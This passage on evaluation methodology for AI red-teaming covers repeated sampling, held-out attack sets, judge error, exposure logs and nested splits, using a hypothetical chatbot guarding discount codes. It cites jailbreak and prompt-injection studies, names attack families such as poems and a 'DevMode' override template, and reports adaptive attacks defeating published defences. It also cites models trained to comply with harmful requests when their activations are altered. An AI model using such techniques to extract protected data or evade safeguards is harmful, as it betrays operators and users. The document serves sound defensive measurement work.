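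Repetition alone can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another jailbreak study and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0, which makes word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original study reported 31% for a single reply to each plain request, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each. Most of the other jailbreaks were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, and the model dates from 2023. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, including the political ones described earlier. Even so, anyone who reports an attack's success rate over 50 tries should also report the rate for 50 plain repetitions.

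The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, then over 50 tries it will record a false success on about 39% of goals, even if the model never misbehaves. A judge that is good enough for single replies may therefore be useless under an any-success rule, unless a person checks the replies it flags.

### A curve instead of a point

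The right number of tries depends on the claim, so evaluators should report the success rate at several budgets. They can't calculate the rates at larger budgets from the single-try rate alone, because those rates also depend on how much the goals differ in difficulty. The table compares two imaginary sets of codes. In both, one message obtains a code 5% of the time on average. In the first set, every code is equally easy to obtain. In the second, the chances follow the Beta(0.2, 3.8) distribution used earlier for messages, so most codes are very hard to obtain and a few are easy.

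| Independent tries per code | Codes obtained, all equally easy | Codes obtained, chances vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% |

CAISI's tests fit the second pattern. When its evaluators made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate on the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working.

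The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One was a trained model that writes text to append to a request, and the other changed letters and capitals at random. The trained model did better with one attempt per request, but by 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%. Results from the first attempt alone would have led anyone facing a patient attacker to prioritise defending against the wrong attack.

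If the attempts are independent, evaluators can draw much of the curve from one log. For a goal with c successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n. Two successes in 100 attempts, for example, give a 19% chance of success within 10. Evaluators average these estimates over the goals. The formula works only up to N = n. Beyond that, it is tempting to put each goal's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K, but this treats any goal without a success so far as impossible. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the results of 1,000, that shortcut was wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average. Fitting a Beta distribution to the requests' success chances reduced the error to 1.7 points.

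None of this applies to a contractor who learns from each reply, because her attempts are not independent. The shop can instead plot the share of codes she had obtained by message 1, 10, 50 and 100. The early points may be a little low, since someone with 100 messages can use the first ten to explore. If the claim is about an attacker with only ten messages, the shop should run a separate test with that limit.

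### The trial unit

Every rate also needs a trial unit for its denominator to count, such as a prompt, a response, a goal or a whole campaign. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four cases, or 1.2% of prompts, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur considers the per-response rate the one that a claim about deployment would need, because users receive responses.

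Kaur argues that a whole campaign of adaptive attacks counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the one before, has run only one trial, because a lucky reply to the fifth probe can determine what the other 95 contain. To get a second trial, the team has to start the procedure again with a different operator or random seed, and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks that evaluators are most likely to make their own results look better than they are by counting adaptive probes as independent trials.

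Attacking many codes does not solve this. Suppose half of all contractors would discover that poems work and obtain 30 of the 50 codes, while the other half would obtain only two. The average over contractors is 32%, but a shop that hires one contractor will measure either 60% or 4%, and either figure will look well supported because it comes from 50 codes. The shop needs more contractors to find out how often contractors think of poems. Testing many codes still helps show how widely one contractor's ideas work, but the shop should report the number of campaigns and the number of codes separately.

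### Registering the plan, and leaving room to explore

Writing the plan down helps only if nobody can quietly revise it, so the shop could give a dated copy to someone outside the team. Kaur recommends registering the categories of harm, the rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. With those on record, the shop can't decide after a bad result that only rose codes mattered.

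During exploratory red-teaming, which comes before this point, the team should be free to change anything. The contractor can try new kinds of attack, the developers can rewrite the judge's instructions, and both may discover that they had the wrong goals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators who refine a test in this way to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guide excludes red-teaming, but its advice on records suits exploratory work well.

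An adaptive attacker has to invent new messages during the measured run, so the registered plan fixes the contractor's limits and the scoring but lets her choose the messages. If a server fails or the judge turns out to be broken, the team can amend the plan, with a date and a reason, and report the result under both versions where possible. Reporting both versions requires a log of every message, reply, setting and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their reanalysis partly because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

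Exploratory results belong in the report, with a label that keeps readers from mistaking them for rates. The label might read, "Exploratory. Found after 212 messages in one campaign; worked on three of five repeats; no success rate estimated." Unplanned discoveries during the measured run need the same kind of label. If the contractor happens to obtain a customer's address, the developers should fix the leak at once, but the shop should not add it to the count of discount codes. A counting rule that someone proposes after seeing the results is also exploratory, however sensible it is.

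### A specification for the garden shop

The shop wants to know whether its new assistant can hold discount codes without a filter on its replies. The shop's registered plan might read as follows.

| Entry | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | The claim concerns skilled outsiders who want codes, not ordinary customers. The shop will launch without a filter only if the main result is below 10%. |
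| Population of goals | All 400 promotions planned for next year, weighted equally. The shop draws 50 at random. |
| Attacker | Three professional testers who have never worked on this chatbot. They know that it holds codes but cannot see the system prompt. |
| Practice | One day each on the new assistant, using 20 expired codes that are not in the test. |
| Target model | One fixed version, system prompt and temperature. The test copy holds one code at a time, so no reply can reveal two. |
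| Attack budget | 100 messages or two hours per code, whichever runs out first. |
| Stopping rule | Work on a code ends at the first confirmed success or when the budget runs out. A campaign ends after all 50 codes, whatever the running total. |
| Success criterion | A customer could get the discount using what the assistant revealed, even if it spelled the code backwards. |
| Judge | A test copy of the checkout accepts or rejects the code. A member of staff then confirms that the code came from the reply and was not a guess. |
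| Counting rule | Each code counts once, if any message obtained it. The main result is the share of codes obtained within 100 messages, averaged over the three testers. The shop also reports the shares at 1, 10 and 50 messages. |
| Trial unit | The campaign. Each tester starts afresh, shares no notes and receives the codes in a different random order. The shop publishes all three results. |
| Permitted changes | Repairs after technical faults, with a dated note. The developers do not alter the assistant until all three campaigns have ended, except to fix a leak of customers' personal data, which ends the test of that version. |
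| Exploratory findings | Anything outside the success criterion, reported separately and without a rate. |

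## Freezing a held-out attack set

The garden shop plans to pay three testers to invent new messages for each code. A cheaper test is to collect a held-out attack set in advance, lock it away until the assistant is finished, and then send the assistant those attacks. The result shows how the assistant handles the attacks in the set and others like them, but not how it would handle a tester who learns from each refusal.

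### Splitting before selecting

The shop already has the 500 messages that obtained a code when the contractor sent her 10,000. It could shuffle them, give 250 to the developers and lock the other 250 away. The locked half would not be a proper held-out set, even though the developers had never seen it, because both halves would contain only messages selected for having obtained a code. If the shop sent the locked 250 to the unchanged chatbot, it should expect 24% of them to work, the same rate as for the full 500, compared with 5% for all 10,000.

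The split therefore has to come before the selection. If the shop had divided the 10,000 messages before the contractor sent any, she could have tried the 5,000 development messages, kept the ones that worked and rewritten them as she liked. No weak messages would have been removed from the 5,000 test messages, so about 250 of those (5%) would work when the shop sent them.

Developers often save only the attacks that succeeded. They can still hold out half of these to check whether a fix stops attacks that weren't used in training. They should also run the held-out half on the old version of the model to allow for the winner's curse, since attacks selected because they succeeded once tend to succeed less often when repeated, even if the model hasn't changed. To estimate how often attacks succeed, they have to collect new ones, because the saved set leaves out the failures.

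Selecting attacks within the development part is fine. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two ways of training models to resist jailbreaks. They split 200 harmful requests evenly into training and test sets, and trained on rewrites that had got past the undefended model. Choosing those rewrites did not affect which requests were in the test set.

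Attacks selected for their success can also enter a set after it has been assembled. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, studied ways to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. To make their 2,000 attacks more challenging, they replaced some that had failed with rewritten versions that succeeded. For the model Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, they replaced 234 attacks, after which 569 of the 2,000 (28%) succeeded. Without the replacements, the figure would have been about 17%. The replacements suit the study, because Gupta and Tembey score the detectors separately on successful and failed attacks, but quoting the 28% as Gemma's attack success rate would be misleading.

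### The procedure

To freeze a held-out set, the shop would take these steps in order.

1. Gather goals and attacks from several sources, including attacks that failed and attacks that nobody has tried. Record who wrote each one, when, from what template, and which models people have tried it on.
2. Put near-duplicates and attacks of the same family into one group.
3. Assign whole groups at random to development or test.
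4. Freeze the test part, along with the judge, the model settings and the counting rule, and compute a hash of the files.
5. Restrict access to one or two people who work on neither the assistant nor the attacks.
6. Log every exposure, meaning every occasion on which a person or program used test material.
7. Run the test once, on the version that the shop intends to launch.
8. Report the rate with the number of groups, the splitting rule, the hash and the log.

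A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint. If the shop gives the hash to an outsider on the day of the freeze, anyone can later confirm that the files haven't changed. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, includes hashes for its split files. A matching hash doesn't show whether anyone has read the files, so the shop also needs restricted access and a log.

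Hashes can also do the random assignment. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests how well fast models sort malicious web requests from ordinary ones. It assigns each item to training, calibration or test by a hash of its text, so identical texts always go to the same split and nobody can move an awkward case by hand. But a paraphrase has a different hash and could go to a different split. For one data source, the paper therefore assigns attacks by a hash of their payload, the part of the request that does the damage, so that no payload appears in two splits. The shop could hash each group's label in the same way. It should add a secret random number before hashing, or try only one labelling, so that nobody can rename groups until the split looks favourable.

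The settings need freezing because a team can tune them to the test set as easily as it can tune a model. *Escalate or Close* sets aside 5% of its data before splitting the rest, and uses that 5% to check things like the wording of its questions. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compares detectors on one frozen split and scores them all at the same fixed threshold, without tuning it for any of them.

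Running the test once means that the developers do not see the result, change the assistant and then run the same test again as though it were still fresh. The plan can still call for ten replies to each attack.

### Paraphrases and families

Suppose the shop has 200 messages in ten families of 20, and each message gets a code 30% of the time. The developers train the assistant on the development half. In this simplified example, training lowers the success rate to 2% for the families the assistant has seen and leaves it at 30% for the others.

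If the shop shuffled the 200 messages individually, every family would almost certainly have members in both halves, and the test would give 2%. If it assigned five whole families to each half, the test would give 30%. Both figures are correct, but the 2% applies to new wordings of tricks the developers had trained against, and the 30% to tricks they had not. A real model would probably learn something that carries over between families, so the gap would be smaller.

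*TRACER* (2026), a training method against prompt injection, uses different maths problems and paraphrases in its training and test sets but deliberately keeps the same attack families in both. The paper therefore limits its claim to "known or family-matched attacks". Testing on new paraphrases shows that the model did more than memorise exact strings, but this is a much weaker result than resistance to new kinds of attack.

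Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how much the choice of split can affect a detector's measured performance. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained classifiers on the internal activations of a language model. He measured AUC, roughly the chance that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.997 on test examples from datasets that also supplied training examples, but fell to 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, holding out whole datasets lowered AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points compared with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets.

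The classifiers seem to have learned partly to recognise where a prompt came from. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognised a dataset's formatting could often label its prompts correctly. Another classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The garden shop could have the same problem if all its attacks came from one contractor and all its harmless messages came from customers, although a held-out dataset isn't the same as a held-out attack family.

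A family split doesn't always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt, which is close to the shop's own problem. It leaves each of four attack families out of training in turn, and on average the detector catches 99.98% of attacks from the family left out, with no false alarms. The detector may have learned what such attacks have in common. The four families may also be similar despite their different names, in which case holding one out removes little information from training.

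### Finding the groups

Software that looks for repeated text will miss many attack families. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compares 311 malicious test examples with 1,342 training examples by counting shared four-word sequences. The highest score for any pair is 0.39, where 1 means complete overlap. Yet both examples in that pair use the same attack template, an order to override earlier instructions and enter "DevMode". Their score is low because the surrounding text is so different. One attack is inside the abstract of a scientific paper and the other is inside a list of symptoms.

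*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checks for shared sequences of 13 words and finds the training prompt closest in meaning to each test prompt. The second check can catch a jailbreak that appears in two collections in different words. The shop should apply both checks to the attack alone, after removing any harmless text around it.

Records of where attacks came from are often better evidence that two attacks are related than similarity scores are. For two types of attack with few real examples, *PIDS-Bench* had a language model write three paraphrases of each example. Attacks produced this way make up 38.7% of its test injections, and the paper warns that they may be less varied than real attacks. A team that knows the source of each paraphrase can group it with its original without any software. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives two phrasings of the same malicious goal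 a shared identifier.

Attacks can also share a goal instead of a template. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that all the prompts in one published attack set contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the character strings added to it. The study rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests, which allows a test on new requests but still covers only one family of attacks.

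When the team can't decide whether two groups of attacks are related, it should merge them. Wrongly separating them can put the same trick on both sides of the split, which a larger sample will not correct, whereas wrongly merging them leaves fewer groups and a less precise result.

### What each split can support

The shop can hold out more than messages, and each choice supports a different claim.

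| Held out | Example | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The developers practise on rose codes, and the test uses tulip codes | How often do known kinds of attack achieve new goals? |
| Attack families | The developers see manager stories, and the test uses poems | How often do new kinds of attack achieve familiar goals? |
| Goals and families | The test uses only poems that ask for tulip codes | How often do new kinds of attack achieve new goals? |
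| Environments | The developers work on web chat, and the test uses the email assistant | Does the protection carry over to another setting? |
| Source models | The attacks come from work on other shops' chatbots | How often do attacks work that nobody tuned on this model? |
| Judge | A program that the search never used scores the replies | Does the result depend on mistakes that the search exploited? |

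In each case, the held-out set supports a claim only about the kinds of attack it samples. The shop needs to hold out many families to make a claim about new kinds of attack in general, because holding out poems only shows how the model handles poems.

*The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that extract private text from a model's context, reports several of these splits separately. One test set combines new private text with attack templates from training, another combines familiar text with new templates, and a "strict" set uses new text and new templates. If the score falls only when the templates are new, the detector has probably learned the old templates. The strict split leaves less data to test on. If the shop reserves half its codes and half its attack families for the test, only a quarter of the possible combinations are new in both respects.

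The main precedent for holding out goals is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, each of which corresponds to a goal here. Mazeika and colleagues assigned 100 behaviours to development and 410 to testing, sampling within categories so that both sets contained similar kinds of behaviour. Developers of attacks and defences may not tune on the test behaviours or on any that mean the same thing. The aim was to measure how well an automated attack works when no researcher adjusts it for each goal. Mazeika and colleagues found only one earlier evaluation of automated red-teaming with an official held-out split. The split does not hold out attack families, so a researcher may develop a template on the 100 development behaviours and use it unchanged on the 410 test behaviours.

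He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, held out both attack families and environments. They started training their defence with six families of prompt injection, on tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. They tested it with five other families in simulated Slack, banking, office and travel tasks. On the model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the held-out attacks fell from 33.3% without the defence to 2.9% with it. This is better evidence than a test on reworded training attacks, because both the attacks and the tasks were unfamiliar to the defence.

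He and colleagues ran a further test with adaptive attackers on only 40 cases because, they explain, the full set would have been too expensive. They chose cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable, so the resulting rates show how the defence performs where the model was weakest, not across all 420 cases in the main test.

### A separate judge for the test

Suppose the true failure rate is a. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of the real failures (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless replies (the false positive rate). Then

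expected measured rate = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

If a model fails on 0.1% of its replies, 100,000 replies will contain 100 failures. A judge that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag 90 of those failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless replies. The measured failure rate is then 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged replies, or about 8%, are real failures.

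The same judge would distort the result only slightly if half the attacks worked, measuring a success rate of 45.5% instead of 50%. With these error rates, it overstates true rates below about 9% and understates higher ones. A judge can therefore perform well on a set of successful jailbreaks and still be too inaccurate to measure the attack success rate of a safe model.

An attack search makes the problem worse. If the contractor keeps whatever the judge flags, about 92% of her first collection will be the judge's mistakes. If she then writes more messages like the ones she kept, she will mostly be learning how to fool the judge. Scoring her final attacks with the same judge would repeat its mistakes. The error rates measured on ordinary replies would no longer apply, because her search has selected for replies that the judge gets wrong.

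A second judge that wasn't used in the search can remove many of these errors if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the shop passes the 1,089 flagged replies to another judge with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it will flag 81 of the real failures and about 10 of the false alarms, so 89% of the replies flagged by both judges will be real failures. If it instead repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, about 500 false alarms will remain, and only 14% of the replies flagged by both will be real failures.

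For this reason, HarmBench has one judge that developers may use during a search and another reserved for final scores. On a sample of 600 responses that people had labelled, the development judge made 51 errors and the test judge 41, with 26 errors in common. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the two are distinct enough, but independent judges would have shared only three or four errors. The test judge was trained on labels from GPT-4, and the development judge on half of the same training set, so both probably reproduce some of GPT-4's mistakes. If a search exploited the development judge's errors, about half of them might therefore carry over into the final score.

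More recent work shows how much results can depend on the judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran Garak, a widely used program that tests language models for vulnerabilities, on three models and had two judges score the same replies to the same attacks. One judge was Garak's default, usually a rule that looks for particular words or patterns, and the other was a language model. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

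Erez and colleagues used a third judge, also a language model, to decide which of the other two was right. It rated Garak's rules correct 72% of the time and the other language model correct 89% of the time. The rules did better in four of the 22 unstable categories, so replacing every rule with a language model would have made some results less accurate. The third judge agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 replies, with ten false alarms and four misses. That is accurate enough to show that the other judges are unstable, but far too inaccurate to measure a failure rate near 0.1%.

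The garden shop avoids most of these errors by using its checkout as the judge. For goals without such a check, people should review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies from the test itself. Reviewing only the flagged replies would reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

### The exposure log

A developer can adapt an assistant to a test set without reading any of its attacks. If she tries two system prompts on the set and keeps the one with the lower total, the total has influenced the design. The log should therefore cover scores and summaries as well as the attacks. The shop's log might look like this.

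| Date | Exposure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The custodian of the set opens all the files to check their format | None, since she works on neither the assistant nor the attacks |
| 17 March | A developer sees the total score on four test families and uses it to choose between two system prompts | The four families move to development |
| 2 April | A slide at a staff meeting shows a test poem, and the contractor is in the room | All the poems move to development |
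| 20 April | The test script sends every remaining attack to the final version | The shop reports the result |

Moving a whole family out of the held-out set uses up many attacks, but a contractor who has seen one attack written as a poem can think of others. The team should decide whether to move the family based only on whether someone has seen part of it. If the team looked at the results first, it could drop a family on which the model did badly and use the exposure as an excuse.

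Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) published something close to an exposure log in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They trained models that refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when someone slightly alters their internal activations. No HarmBench behaviour was in the training data, but the researchers checked the models on the first 100 behaviours every 50 training steps and used the results to choose a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training. Their appendix describes "two holdout levels" and lists which later experiments reused the monitored behaviours. For example, the attack on internal activations reused them, while a test with 60 direct requests used behaviours that had played no part in choosing the checkpoint. The researchers also used HarmBench's development judge for monitoring and its test judge for the final evaluations.

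A reader can use such a list to decide how much each exposure matters. The untouched behaviours are still the safer evidence, although Jiang and colleagues note that the monitoring never recorded how the models fared in the later attacks, so the researchers could not directly select for those results.

He et al. similarly cited part of their held-out test to support a design decision. When they compared four training algorithms, they reported the success rate of ChatInject, one of their five held-out attack families, which was 2.4% with the algorithm they chose and between 5.6% and 8.8% with the others. This probably had little effect on the final average, because the chosen algorithm also did best on the training reward, but the four untouched families would be cleaner evidence than all five.

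An automated search can also rediscover a held-out attack family without a leak. In a pilot experiment by He and colleagues, a program that generated attacks for training settled largely on two templates, both of which are among the five test families. After a search, the custodian should compare the generated attacks with the test set and report any family the search reproduced, since that family is no longer new to the defence.

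### Old and weak attacks

An attack set that is new to the shop's developers may still overlap with the model's training data, which may include published jailbreaks and discussions of how to stop them. *Escalate or Close* raises this concern about its own held-out families, because model providers do not fully document their training data. For Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021, the paper looked at a model trained before then, whose training data could not have described it. The shop could similarly report separate results for attacks written after the model's training data ends.

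Public test sets also stop being fully held out as people reuse them. HarmBench's development set has only 80 behaviours that do not involve images. Shah and colleagues used 100 HarmBench behaviours to train text models, so at least 20 came from the official test set. This does not affect their own split, but the official test set is no longer entirely new to the models they trained.

Attacks that are too weak make any assistant look safe. The shop can check for this by running the frozen set on a model without the new defence, ideally through the custodian so that the developers see no details. If only 1% of the attacks work there, a result of 0% with the defence means little. In a pilot by He et al., each of the five held-out attack families succeeded against the undefended model between 25% and 46% of the time, which left room for the defence to show an effect.

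Even attacks that work well on an undefended model may fail to test a defence. Shah and colleagues tested their two defences on GPT-OSS-20B and found that fixed prompt injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first and 29.6% against the second. On a different benchmark, with attackers trained against each defended model, the rates were 57.4% for the first and 37.0% for the second, which reversed the order of the defences.

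## Running the attack search inside a nested split

A real attacker can study a defence and change her approach, which a frozen attack doesn't allow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt or train the model on known attacks. Others put a detector before or after the model, or rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

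The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Some of the comparisons use a single benchmark, AgentDojo, which gives AI agents simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Its own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompt-based defences, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. The most resistant defence, a detector called PIGuard, still failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because each test followed the original paper's set-up.

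That work aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so the attackers had plenty of computing power and no fixed budget. The garden shop wants to measure how often a defined attacker succeeds, and adaptive attacks bring the selection problem back into that measurement. If the shop uses the same codes to decide which attacks to keep and to score them, the measured rate will be too high.

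### Twenty equally good methods

Suppose the contractor develops 20 attack methods and tries each on the same 50 codes. Every method has a 20% chance of obtaining any given code, independently of the others, so no method is better than another. Each should obtain 10 codes on average, but luck will typically move the total up or down by about three.

Let F(k) be the probability that a single method obtains at most k codes. The best of the 20 obtains at most k with probability F(k)²⁰, so its expected total is

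Σ [1 − F(k)²⁰], summed over k from 0 to 49

which comes to about 15.5 codes, or 31%. If the contractor takes her best method to 50 new codes, she should expect to obtain 10 of them, or 20%.

The inflation depends on the number of methods and the number of codes. With five methods, the best score would average about 27%, and with 20 methods and 500 codes, about 23%. Real methods also tend to succeed on the same easy codes, so their scores rise and fall together and picking the best one inflates the result less. Selection can add several points to a rate, or even ten, but it could not turn a true rate of about 1% into the 95% that Nasr and colleagues measured.

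### The nested procedure

Nested red-teaming removes this inflation while leaving the attacker free to adapt. With 50 codes, the shop would proceed as follows.

1. Fix the version of the assistant, the budget per code, the counting rule and the outer judge, which will produce the final scores.
2. Put related codes into groups, as for a frozen set, and assign whole groups at random to five outer folds of about ten codes each.
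3. Set one fold aside. The other 40 codes are the inner goals.
4. Run the whole attack search on the inner goals, using a separate inner judge. The search includes inventing methods, choosing between them, tuning their settings and deciding when to stop.
5. Freeze the attacker that comes out of the search, with all its messages, programs, settings and rules.
6. Let the frozen attacker loose on the ten outer codes, at the stated budget.
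7. Score the assistant's new responses with the outer judge.
8. Lock away everything that the search produced, and repeat steps 3 to 7 from a fresh start for each of the other folds.
9. Average the results over all 50 codes, and report the result for each fold as well.

In symbols, let G₋ₖ be the goals outside fold k, and let A(G₋ₖ) be the attacker that the search produces from them. The estimate is

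α̂ = (1/N) Σₖ Σ J(A(G₋ₖ), g), where the inner sum runs over the goals g in fold k

N is the number of goals, and J is 1 if the outer judge finds that the attacker achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. Each goal counts once, and the attacker tested on it was developed without it.

The next table applies this to the 20 equally good methods, with invented but typical results. For simplicity, it assumes that a method always gets the same result on the same code. Method 7 has the best overall result, succeeding on 15 of the 50 codes, so the contractor would have reported 30% for it.

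| Outer fold | Method chosen on the inner codes | Inner codes obtained | Outer codes obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Method 7 | 14 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | Method 7 | 12 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| 3 | Method 7 | 13 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | Method 12 | 12 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| 5 | Method 12 | 12 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| All | | 63 of 200 (31.5%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The nested estimate also rises when the search finds a method that really is better. If one of the 20 methods succeeded 40% of the time and the other 19 succeeded 20% of the time, a search on 40 inner codes would pick the better method about four times in five. The nested estimate would average about 36%, rather than 40%, because the contractor would sometimes settle on a weaker method.

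All of this depends on step 4 containing every decision that could draw on the goals. Choosing the method once with all 50 codes, and tuning only its settings inside the folds, lets the outer codes influence the choice of method and brings back most of the inflation. Keeping the codes from the contractor also doesn't help if the developers trained the assistant to protect those particular codes, because the result would then show how well the assistant guards familiar codes and could understate how often new ones leak.

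### Where the idea comes from

"Nested red-teaming" is only a descriptive name for a design that comes from nested cross-validation, a method for testing statistical models. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher leaves out part of the data, trains a model on the rest, tests it on that part, and repeats this for other parts. Researchers often use the results to choose a model's settings, then report the lowest error as the error to expect on new data.

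Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how misleading it can be to report the lowest cross-validation error found during tuning. They simulated data sets of 40 samples in two equal classes, each sample with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to its class, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. When they tuned one type of classifier, the lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8%. In 18.5% of the data sets it was below 30%, which a researcher might have mistaken for evidence of a useful medical test.

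To correct this, they treated the tuning as part of the training. They left out one sample, repeated the entire tuning on the other 39, tested the result on the sample left out, and did this for all 40 samples. The average estimated error was now 54.2%, slightly too high instead of much too low. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That would fit another of their simulations, in which the classes really differed and the nested estimate was 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. But it can't explain the result for pure noise, where extra data don't help. There, the likelier cause is that taking one sample out of a class of 20 leaves 19 against 20 in the training data, which tilts the classifier slightly towards the wrong class. The shop can avoid a similar imbalance by spreading each kind of promotion evenly over the folds.

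*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* reports that the statistician Stone had already described the same procedure under another name, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice. In a later simulation, in *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance*, an outer loop reduced the bias, which was most evident when the signal was weak or the sample small. Red-team tests often have small samples too, since people have to write and check the goals.

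The five folds produce five different attackers, so the nested rate, which is their average, describes the search and not any one attacker. It estimates what a contractor who works this way, with about this many codes to practise on, will typically achieve on a new code. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about cross-validation, where the estimated error describes the method of building a model and not a specific model. The shop may still want a single collection of strong attacks for its developers to study. It can get one by running the search once more on all 50 codes, but that leaves no unused codes for scoring the collection.

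### Reusable attacks and searches that start again for each goal

Some attacks can be reused for any code. One example is a message with a blank for the promotion's name. Another is a program trained to write attacks, because the shop can freeze the program and give it a new code to target. Other attacks require a new search for every goal. A tester with 100 messages per code revises the attempt after each refusal, and the message that finally obtains the tulip code may not work for the rose code. GCG, an automated attack, also searches for a new string of characters for each request.

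If the attack is reusable, the outer codes should affect it only by filling in the blank. If the attacker searches separately for each goal, she gets feedback on the outer code, but this isn't leakage. A real attacker who wanted the tulip code would also work on the tulip code, so the search is part of the attack the shop is measuring. She does have to settle the design of her search on the inner codes, such as which openings she tries and when she gives up on an approach.

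| | Reusable attack | New search for each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the outer fold | The messages, or the trained program that writes them | The search method, its settings and its stopping rule |
| Free to change on an outer goal | Only the details of the goal | The messages, within the budget per goal |
| Typical leak | Someone drops a message because it failed on outer codes | Someone improves the method after watching it fail on outer codes |

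A search on an outer goal can use the inner judge to decide what to try next, but it should never have access to the outer judge's verdicts, because it may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. The attacker should also start each outer code without notes from earlier ones. Otherwise she gains experience as she goes, and the average success rate will depend on how many codes there were. A team that cannot prevent this can vary the order of the codes and check whether attacks succeed more often on the later ones.

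Whether evaluators should resend a successful message depends on the claim they are testing. In the shop's test, the first confirmed success counts because a code is lost as soon as the assistant reveals it. A different attacker might rehearse on her own copy of an email assistant and then send her victim one email. Some of her messages will have worked in rehearsal by luck, so to measure her success rate, the evaluators should send the message she chose to a fresh copy of the assistant and score only that reply.

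*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against prompt injection using a reusable attacker, a small language model trained by reinforcement learning from the target model's replies. Peng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each version of the target, Qwen3.6-27B, using 100 examples from one dataset. They then froze each attacker and gave it ten attempts at each of 1,024 examples from another dataset, counting an example as a success if any attempt worked. They also ran six fixed attacks and counted an example as a success if any of the six worked.

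| Version of the target model | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% |
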